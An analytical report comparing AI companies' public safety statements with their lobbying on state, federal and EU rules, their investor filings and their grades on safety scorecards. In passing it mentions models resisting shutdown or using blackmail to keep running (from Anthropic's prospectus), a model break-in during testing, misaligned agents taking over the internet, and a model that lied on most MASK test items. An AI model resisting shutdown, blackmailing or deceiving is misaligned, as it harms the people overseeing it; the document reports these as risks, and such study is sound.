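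If the Institute is right, OpenAI opposed audits 15 months after Altman, its chief executive, recommended them to the Senate, and its position was inconsistent with his testimony. If Wiener is right, OpenAI objected only to a state acting in place of Congress, which is consistent with Altman's request for a federal agency. The letter alone is not enough to determine whether OpenAI was consistent.

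According to the Institute, OpenAI lobbied European Union officials in 2023 to weaken parts of the AI Act, arguing that models like GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for specific uses. The Act covers 27 countries, so worry about a patchwork of local rules cannot explain this lobbying, which suggests that OpenAI's objections were not limited to state laws. Altman could answer that his testimony was about models more powerful than GPT-4, which is a reasonable but limited defence.

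In 2025 OpenAI also supported federal preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. It said a single national framework would be better for innovation. No such framework existed, and that year's attempt in Congress would have blocked state rules without creating federal ones. OpenAI's safety statements and policy positions from 2023 to 2025 are therefore best described as inconsistent, though the European evidence is open to argument.

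OpenAI's position changed in 2026, when it backed Illinois's SB 315, which requires the largest developers to undergo yearly independent audits. Both the audits and their imposition by a state had been in dispute in 2024. OpenAI's support committed it to little, since the audits do not begin until January 2028 and the largest fine is $3 million, or about 40 minutes of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Still, the support matches what Altman told the Senate.

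In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. This too is close to what Altman proposed in 2023. It would improve on OpenAI's 2025 position if the national law required audits at least as strict as those in Illinois. A national law that replaced the Illinois audits with voluntary testing would repeat the problem of 2025.

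### Where each company stood

Six measures show most clearly what the five companies wanted: SB 1047, SB 315, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (a safety law for frontier developers), federal preemption and the EU's code of practice. Developers can sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | SB 315 (2026) | Federal preemption | EU code (2025) |
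|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Disputed | Asked the governor to match California's law | Supported | Supported in 2025 | Signed |
| Anthropic | "Support if amended", then cautiously favourable | Supported | Supported, after its policy head criticised an earlier version | Supported | Opposed in 2025; reportedly backed a draft with some preemption in October 2026 | Signed |
| Google | "Oppose unless amended" | Opposed, through a trade group only | Opposed, through trade groups only | – | Wanted federal rules instead of state rules in 2025 | Signed |
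| Meta | Lobbied against it, registered "concerns" | No position before it passed | Opposed, through trade groups only | – | Supported in 2025 | Refused to sign |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported it | No public position | No public position | – | No public position | Signed the safety chapter only |

A dash means that no position is on record in the sources for this table.

Google and Meta let industry groups argue for them on the RAISE Act. Meta belongs to Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which all opposed it. Google's association TechNet opposed SB 53, arguing that its reporting requirements could expose trade secrets and security weaknesses. Google and Meta pay dues to these groups and could have publicly contradicted them, so the groups' positions are some evidence of the companies' own. But they are weaker evidence than a signed letter, because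 a large association usually takes positions that most of its members can tolerate.

Musk supported SB 1047, which most of his rivals opposed. xAI was then much smaller than OpenAI or Google, but the bill would have applied to it too. He has taken no public position on the later state laws in the table, so it is unclear whether he still supports that kind of regulation.

Anthropic and OpenAI both support state AI laws now, but they want different things from them. *The State AI Law War* (Tokmakov, 2026), a California lawyer's account that relies on reporting by Politico, describes Anthropic's approach as a ratchet, with each state going further than the last. After Illinois, the company supported language in a Massachusetts bill that would require leading developers to use independent evaluators of catastrophic risk. OpenAI wants states to copy one another until they have in effect created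 a national standard, an approach its policy chief, Chris Lehane, calls "reverse federalism". Each strategy suits its company to some extent, since Anthropic sells itself as the careful developer and OpenAI wants predictable costs.

### The amendments companies asked for

Readers can learn little from a company's registered position on a bill without knowing what changes it requested. Two companies could request the same changes while one registers "support if amended" and the other registers "oppose unless amended", which sounds less friendly.

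In July 2024 Anthropic asked for several changes to SB 1047, including removing most of the attorney general's power to penalise developers before any harm had happened and dropping a planned state agency. Wiener accepted much of this in August. He removed the agency, limited early enforcement to imminent threats to public safety and relaxed the legal standard of care. Dario Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain of this.

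The change to enforcement weakened the bill considerably, because limited liability reduces the effect of any penalty imposed after a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that legislators did not yet know which tests would be useful and might impose pointless ones. That concern was fair in 2024, but it is a better argument for simple early requirements than for waiting for a disaster.

OpenAI pressed New York Governor Kathy Hochul to match California's law rather than exceed it, but according to Tokmakov, the New York law went further. While California legislators were working on SB 53, OpenAI had similarly urged Governor Gavin Newsom to "harmonize" state requirements with federal and global frameworks.

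### Three collections of company positions

Three organisations have already done much of this comparison. They use different selection rules, and all three want stronger AI regulation than governments have passed.

AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what developers do about safety, gathers companies' positions on each bill from letters, registers and press reports. It includes positions that make a company look good and records trade groups' positions separately from their members'. Its compiler regards SB 53 and the RAISE Act as weak laws and gives little credit to a company that supports only those.

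The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies partly on policy engagement. This indicator covers the same laws company by company and includes Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which helped draft national standards. The Institute also has its own position in the policy debate, having organised the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. Its indicator does not always distinguish companies that stayed silent from those whose positions the Institute could not find.

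The two collections interpret OpenAI's letter to Newsom on harmonised rules differently. AI Lab Watch counts it as opposition to SB 53, while the Institute lists OpenAI as having no public stance on the bill. Both readings are defensible, because asking Newsom to accept federal or foreign standards instead of the state's own is not neutral, but OpenAI did not ask him to veto the bill. The table therefore lists OpenAI's position as disputed.

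The third collection, *Artificial Guarantees*, is by ControlAI, a campaign group that wants strict limits on advanced AI. It sets "What They Say" beside "What They Do" for Anthropic and OpenAI. It gathers only inconsistent statements, shifting positions and broken promises, so it cannot show how common contradictions are, though it can prove that particular ones happened.

Some of the contrasts ControlAI draws between developers' statements are strong. OpenAI once justified its nonprofit status as a way to stay accountable to humanity as a whole, and Altman later told shareholders that the company was considering a for-profit form. Other contrasts are weaker. ControlAI lists Anthropic's lobbying against testing and auditing in a California bill, but omits Amodei's later letter in the bill's favour. It also criticises Altman for warning of "lights out for all of us" and later saying that AGI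 would change the world less than people think, but he may have revised his forecast, which would not break a promise.

### Anthropic's statements and the October draft

The most serious recent charge of inconsistency concerns Anthropic, and it is easier to follow with the dates side by side.

In January 2026, Anthropic's position was that transparency laws were the right place to start (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In June, Amodei went much further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to aircraft and called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. He said the government should be able to block the release of any model that posed unacceptable risks in these areas.

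In October, Anthropic's lobbyists supported an industry draft of a federal bill. According to Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the think tank LawAI, the draft would have preempted certain state AI laws and stopped the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed imminent catastrophic harm (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for federal legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises them as follows:

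- Developers would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model with unacceptable risks.
- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to that of an employee.
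- A much more capable model could not help build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.
- Regulators would hold back models whose abilities crossed set thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

If Bullock describes the draft accurately, Anthropic's support for it was inconsistent with the company's statements on the power to block models. Amodei wanted a broad power in June and a broader one in November, so a change of mind cannot explain why his company supported a narrow one in between. Bullock writes that Anthropic's "party line" seems to be that the bill was a mistake, which he does not find plausible. The exception for imminent harm also resembles the one that Anthropic obtained in SB 1047 two years earlier, which makes a drafting accident less likely.

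Preemption is harder to judge. Unlike the 2025 attempt, which Amodei fought, the October draft offered a federal law in exchange. In his November essay, quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. "Primarily" and "most" leave room for preempting a few state laws, so preemption can't be judged without knowing which laws the draft would have overridden.

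Two of Bullock's claims about Anthropic go too far. He claims that it has used its influence to support exactly one federal bill, but the November essay also endorses three bills on chips and export controls, so his claim holds at most for safety legislation. He also thinks that everything in Anthropic's lobbying record fits a company that wants as little democratic oversight as possible, but such a company would have had little reason to back audits in Illinois and then push for independent evaluators in Massachusetts.

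He does, however, propose a fair test, in which someone writes the federal bill that Amodei describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports the bill. Amodei has said that passing as much of the five principles as possible will be one of his top priorities. Within a year or so, Anthropic's lobbying reports and letters should show whether he has made it one.

### What Anthropic tells investors

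Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), allows a new comparison with Amodei's essays. False statements in the prospectus carry stricter legal liability than false statements in the essays. The prospectus and the essays also have different readers, and a company has reasons to sound more alarmed to one audience than to the other.

The documents broadly agree on catastrophic risk. Anthropic's prospectus warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports warnings that models might resist shutdown or use blackmail to keep themselves running. Risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

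The length of a company's list of dangers is poor evidence of candour, because a thorough list protects the company if shareholders later sue. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) refers to repeated mentions of existential risk, whereas Mowshowitz found only brief ones and thought Anthropic treated the problem of controlling its models as an ordinary technical matter. He concluded that the company was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

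Amodei had been more specific in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A dated forecast is more useful to the public than a list of things that could go wrong because people can check it later.

Anthropic warns investors that a serious accident at any developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business". This warning is consistent with the company's public calls for regulation, though critics could take it as proof that Anthropic privately dreads the laws it asks for. A law can be good for the public and expensive for Anthropic, and the company has to disclose the expense either way.

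Amodei uses "pacing" to mean slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work can keep up. In September he committed Anthropic to using embedded evaluators unilaterally, and said that the other steps needed coordination between companies and governments. The prospectus is consistent with his position on these points. Mowshowitz found the same division between unilateral and coordinated steps there, and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes Anthropic telling investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

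They fit less well on recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems build their own successors. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that developers must pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making self-improvement the core of the business plan, with Anthropic claiming that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. The prospectus gives little sign that the chief executive had doubts about pursuing it at all.

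Anthropic can partly reconcile its public statements with its business plan. In November Amodei distinguished between AI that assists human researchers and AI that builds a successor with no human involved, and he opposed only the second. If the business plan refers to the first, there is no contradiction. But nothing obliges the company to stop there, and its warning about losing to rivals gives reason to expect pressure to go further. Whether the plan and the statements are consistent is therefore undetermined, though inconsistency seems more likely.

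Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic did slow down on its own. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old, so delaying a model probably costs the company revenue.

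Here the company did more than it had told investors to expect, which supports Mowshowitz's view that the prospectus understated its caution. The steps are modest, however. Reuters noted, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, that the 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require. Amodei also calls the measures experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, to $98.85, compared with a listing price of $83. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that shareholders would punish a short delay.

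### The calls to slow down

In the November essay, Anthropic called for some kind of restraint for the third time in six months. In June it advocated a pause on AI development if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). In September Amodei replaced the conditional pause with pacing, which he said would not mean halting training. By November he was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

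A company that asks for a pause only if its competitors in several countries agree to it risks very little, and risks nothing if it believes they never will. The June statement is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would give up. The condition is reasonable, and rests on the argument Anthropic gave in February for dropping its own pledge to pause. The company has at least acted on that argument by asking governments to bind everyone.

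Other leaders quickly agreed with the September essay. Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and wrote that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Musk posted that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk then added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

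Musk's addition removes most of what he had agreed to. Amodei mainly feared AI improving itself inside the companies, and holding back public releases would do little about that or about break-ins during testing like the one at Hugging Face.

Governments did not provide the coordination that the plan needs, at least at first. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that whoever wins AI wins, and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. The companies' support for coordination therefore did not require them to give anything up that autumn. Outsiders can, however, check whether OpenAI keeps its promise to admit evaluators.

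In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to companies setting the pace of AI development at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares while boasting of a $30 trillion market. He wants regulators to change the incentives because he believes "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money".

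Karpf's objection applies best to the voluntary part of the September plan. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Amodei defended that part by arguing that laws take time while AI advances quickly, so companies should set standards together while laws are being made. In November he accepted that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public. That brings him close to Karpf on the principle, although they might still disagree about who should write the rules.

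Some critics think that even binding versions of Amodei's principles would achieve too little. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposed waiting periods were too short to stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, Common Dreams reports. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody can yet reliably tell whether a new model will be dangerous, so official approval could legitimize companies carrying on as before. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. Anthropic would probably oppose their bill, which would be consistent with Amodei's public statement that he does not want a ban.

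### Three defences of the companies

Companies often reply that they can oppose one bill and still want regulation. This is true, and some bills are bad, but the reply is more convincing when a company names the provision it objects to, proposes a replacement and later supports a bill of similar strength. Anthropic did all of this between 2024 and 2026, although its replacement for SB 1047 was weaker than the original. OpenAI later supported a bill of similar strength in Illinois. Google and Meta have argued for federal rules instead of state ones, but they did not support SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act before they passed or failed. Until either company backs a specific binding safety bill, there is little reason to believe that they object only to the details.

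Critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it shapes rules to protect itself from competition. Amodei's detractors in Silicon Valley say he wants to slow AI down and shut out competitors, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), and David Sacks has attacked the company's support for regulation. The newsletter Newcomer replied to Sacks that Anthropic is sincere, since its founders worried about dangerous AI well before ChatGPT made the subject popular, and added that supporting regulation has also turned out to be good business.

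Both could be right, so it is more useful to ask which rivals a rule would hurt. If an audit under SB 315 cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.02% of its revenue on it, based on its 2026 pace of about $44 billion a year. A developer just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold would spend 2%, and a start-up below the threshold would pay nothing. The rule would therefore favour Anthropic over mid-sized rivals, but it would not keep new companies out.

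Amodei's proposed speed limits would have mixed effects on competition. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every developer would preserve the leader's advantage because it would delay everyone equally. He acknowledged in September that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A capability threshold would narrow the lead, because the most advanced developer would reach it first and have to wait while others caught up. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would not have proposed thresholds, although Amodei has not suggested specific values for them.

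The charge of regulatory capture is strongest on China, where Anthropic's commercial interest is hardest to separate from its stated principles. Amodei wants tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China, and measures against Chinese companies that train on the outputs of American models. Yeni Şafak reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Export controls would hold back some of the competitors that are doing most to push Anthropic's prices down. There are also serious security reasons for the controls, and Amodei held these views before the price war.

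Companies say that their positions change with the evidence. In June, Amodei said that the form of the risks was unclear in 2023 and 2024, so Anthropic asked for transparency first and intended to support stricter laws once it understood the danger better. The hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview then showed that the danger was real. The order of events supports his account, since he asked for transparency in January and for binding tests in June, after the model's abilities had become known.

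Dario Amodei's earlier record fits this account less well. In July 2023, when the evidence was much weaker, he told the Senate that the country needed a testing and auditing regime for new models. Anthropic then sought to limit early enforcement in SB 1047 and spent 2025 supporting laws that mainly required disclosure. In June 2026 Amodei returned to roughly his 2023 recommendation. His June essay also gave a second explanation, that transparency "felt like all that was possible" politically. That explains Anthropic's 2025 position better than the evidence does, but not why the company asked for weaker enforcement in 2024, when California's legislature was about to pass something stronger.

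OpenAI's record from 2023 to 2026 is similar. Both chief executives asked for strict regulation when no bill containing it was close to passing, and both companies resisted when one was. Their 2026 proposals are again stricter than any law in force, so how the companies respond to the next federal bill with real power to stop a model will be better evidence of their positions than anything either man has written.

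## Scorecards and studies of whether companies keep their commitments

A company can oppose a safety law and still do most of what it would have required, or endorse a law and neglect its own promises. Several research groups have therefore tried to score what companies do, collecting evidence and rating each company against the same list of practices or promises. The scores allow comparisons that a few case histories do not, but they can cover only what outsiders can see.

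### The AI Safety Index

The most detailed scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The fourth edition came out in July 2026 and was still the latest on the Institute's website in early December. The Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six domains. One indicator is whether independent experts test a model before its release. The staff also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered.

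Seven outside experts, most of them professors of machine learning or specialists in governance, then gave each company a letter grade in each domain. They graded against written standards rather than on a curve. In existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, a C means a basic strategy with limited safeguards and an F means no credible strategy. Each expert graded only the domains in their own field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domains, on a scale where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0.

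| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, July 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Overall grade, July 2026 | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| Overall grade, December 2025 | C+ | C+ | C | D | D |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
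| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

The other four companies scored 0.88 (Z.ai), 0.87 (Alibaba Cloud), 0.47 (DeepSeek) and 0.33 (the French company Mistral).

Letter grades can exaggerate small differences in score. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04, OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. One passage of the Institute's report gives OpenAI a C+, while the scorecard gives it a C.

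Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between December and July, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework and run more tests. xAI failed to answer the survey for the first time, and graders criticised it over reports that its chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of people, including minors. But the Institute had also added indicators on major safety incidents and military use to the current harms domain, so part of xAI's fall may come from the new questions rather than worse conduct.

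Companies still score lowest on existential safety. In the December edition, none scored above a D, according to The Independent. Anthropic and OpenAI have since reached a D+, although one grader called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

The Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad set of tests and its use of outside testers. The Hugging Face break-in came days after the Index was published. The grade was not exactly wrong, because the domain measures how thoroughly a company looks for dangerous abilities, not how securely it contains a model during testing. But it would have badly misled a reader who took it as a sign that OpenAI was unlikely to have such an accident. The business technology site eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly warns that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use.

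In the survey, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. It also disclosed that some outside testing had finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for a while. This matters because a dangerous model can do harm inside a company before its release.

### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

The Index mostly grades companies against the experts' idea of good practice. Other studies grade companies against the companies' own promises, which avoids arguments about whether the standard is fair.

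In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the commitments, using what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 companies at zero.

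A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, not necessarily that the company broke it. A company that guards its weights well may score badly because it says little about its defences to avoid helping thieves. The Future of Life Institute left the security of weights out of its Index because companies rarely disclose it. This avoids penalising companies that protect their weights quietly, but lets those that protect them badly escape notice.

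xAI made no promise to the White House, so it does not appear in the study at all. A study of kept promises cannot penalise a company for promising nothing.

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers pledged to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The Future of Life Institute tracks this pledge as one of its indicators. It rates Anthropic's framework as published and "substantially implemented", but the source for the second part is Anthropic's own survey answer. Meta has the same rating, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are "in progress". It would be surprising if Meta, with a C- for its framework, were really further ahead than OpenAI, with a C+. A company can easily get a better rating by describing its progress more generously.

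The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks the same frameworks through its Watchtower dashboard, which records changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI published a full framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. The framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The Institute lists the Seoul pledge as "in progress" without mentioning any of this, though its graders concluded elsewhere that xAI's thresholds were "effectively non-binding".

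### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, measures only how much developers disclose about their models. It scores them on 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering areas such as training data, computing power and the effects of a model after release. In the first edition, in October 2023, ten developers averaged 37 points out of 100, and Meta scored highest with 54. The average rose to 58 in May 2024 and fell to 40 in December 2025. Stanford had changed both the indicators and the list of companies by then, so the fall does not mean that every developer disclosed less. In 2025 IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14.

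Meta led the first Foundation Model Transparency Index partly because anyone could download its Llama 2 model and learn a lot from it directly. Meta has never ranked near the top of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Both results can be correct, because a company can be open about a model it has tested poorly, and some people who worry about misuse think releasing the weights is itself the danger.

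### Responsible AI in words and in chatbots

Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson examined four chatbots, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. They read company websites and technical documents and put questions to the chatbots themselves. George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025) summarises what they found:

- Google and OpenAI mention responsible AI or something similar on their websites, but xAI and DeepSeek do not.
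- None of the four explains on its website how responsible AI shapes its chatbot, or names who is accountable for harm the chatbot causes.
- In the technical documents of Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, terms for responsible AI make up 0.004% of the words.
- The chatbots gave vague or evasive answers about fairness, inclusivity and democratic values.

The missing names are the most useful finding for accountability, since people cannot demand an explanation from someone they cannot identify. The word count is much weaker evidence, even though 0.004% is only one word in 25,000. A chapter on whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon might contain none of the terms and still describe responsible work, and a company could raise its percentage by adding a page of slogans.

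The chatbots' answers are even weaker evidence. The researchers took vague replies as a sign that the companies had not trained their models on these principles. But chatbots often have little information about their own training, and their vagueness about democratic values could come from companies training them to stay neutral on political questions. The sample also leaves out Anthropic and Meta, so it covers only three of the five American frontier developers.

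### One release, two verdicts on Google

Google has promised in its Frontier Safety Framework to re-evaluate a model whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The two trackers came to different conclusions about how well Google keeps this promise.

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that further safety tests by Google had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a report of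 a model's abilities and test results. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along. If so, people used a frontier model for seven days while Google cited its predecessor's evaluations.

The Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI. Its staff chose one flagship model per company and looked at what the company had published by June. Google's was Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose model card was out by then. According to the evidence sheet, Google changed the model after its final safety evaluations but described all the changes. The sheet also supplements the card with details from the older report on Gemini 3 Pro.

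The verdicts differ mostly because of timing. The Institute checked Google's documents on one date, and the Midas Project checked whether they existed on the day people started using the model. None of the Index's 37 indicators measures how promptly a company reports. Gallagher's inference about the seven days is plausible, but only Google knows which model was running, and it says otherwise. Even on Google's account, a jump from 31.1% to 84.6% looks like a material increase in performance, and the public had no report of the further tests.

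Which method is better depends on the purpose. The Index would miss any lapse that a company fixes before the cut-off date, and a tracker of violations leaves out the many reports that came out on time.

### Whether ownership form predicts the score

The Index has the longest list of scores to compare with the companies' ownership. The table uses each company's ownership status on 3 June 2026, the cutoff date for evidence.

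| Company | Legal form | Listed | Who controlled the board | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | No | Mostly the Long-Term Benefit Trust | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | No | OpenAI Foundation | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Ordinary corporation | Yes | Alphabet's founders | 2.01 |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Yes | Mark Zuckerberg | 1.32 |
| xAI | Ordinary corporation, part of SpaceX | No, until later in June | Elon Musk | 0.65 |

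The two PBCs average about 2.5, the two listed companies about 1.7, and the three founder-controlled companies about 1.3. At first sight, this reflects well on Anthropic's and OpenAI's structures.

Part of the relationship is built into the Index, because one of its indicators gives higher scores to companies whose legal structure lets them put safety ahead of profit. But if the whole governance domain is left out, the five companies stay in the same order and their scores barely change.

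The small number of companies is a bigger problem. If the order of the five were random, the two PBCs would still take the first two places one time in ten. Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce less than one time in 20, and no split of five companies can meet that standard. Six companies, three of each kind, would just miss it, because the three PBCs would take the top three places by chance exactly one time in 20. Counting all nine companies in the Index lowers the odds to one in 36, but the extra four are French or Chinese and face different laws.

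Studying more companies would not solve the other problem, which is that founders choose the structure. The beliefs that led Anthropic's founders to leave OpenAI could explain both Anthropic's unusual structure and its large safety programme. Scores also vary widely among companies with the same structure. Google scores 0.69 more than Meta, although both are ordinary listed corporations controlled by their founders, while OpenAI, which has a different structure, scores only 0.27 more than Google. OpenAI's grade fell and Meta's rose between the last two editions, though neither company changed its legal form. IBM, an ordinary listed company without a controlling founder, scored highest in Stanford's latest transparency index.

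Anthropic may soon provide a slightly better test. Its November listing brought in public shareholders and founder control but left the trust in place. If its scores fall sharply over the next few editions and its rivals' scores do not, that would be some evidence that the listing made a difference, though a change at one company could have many other causes.

### What the scores reward

A company's public record can mislead the graders. The Future of Life Institute listed xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation in its Summer 2025 scorecard, but xAI had quietly given up that status in May 2024 and still described itself in court as a benefit corporation a year later. The Institute corrected the entry in its next edition. It acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

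Written policies are easier to score than conduct. The Institute rated companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 items, each from 0 to 10, and gave no points where it found no information. Google's survey answers brought its average to 5.6, slightly above OpenAI's 5.4, although OpenAI publishes its policy and Google DeepMind does not. Meta got full marks for its rules against retaliation, but graders noted that it was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company. The panel took that enforcement into account when it gave Meta a D+ for governance.

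Even a study of conduct can reveal little if the company writes itself an easy rule. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. An auditor who checked Anthropic against the legally binding framework would probably pass the company, and would learn nothing about the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, from which Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

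How the domains are weighted matters less at the top of the Index than in the middle. Anthropic leads five of the six domains, and OpenAI matches or beats Google in every domain by letter grade, so almost any weighting keeps these three in the same order. Lower down, xAI would be roughly level with Z.ai and Alibaba without the current harms domain. The headline finding that no company earned more than a C+ depends on the existential safety domain. Without it, Anthropic would have a B- and OpenAI a C+. People who think loss of control over AI is the main danger will want to keep that domain, while people who find the danger remote will think it lowers every company's grade for no reason.

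The Institute also campaigns on AI. It organised the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Of the 37 indicators, one rewards companies for endorsing that statement and another for answering the Institute's survey. Among the seven graders, Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The Institute says it chose the panel for expertise and the absence of conflicts of interest. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see whether graders with different views disagreed.

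The treatment of military work shows how much discretion the panel has. xAI has committed to military AI "without ideological constraints", and Google, Meta and OpenAI have all dropped earlier bans on military use. But the graders explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon two uses of its model. They objected to Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amodei said he did not know whether the military had used Claude in the strike. The reported link is serious, but it is hard to see why only one company's military work should have counted.

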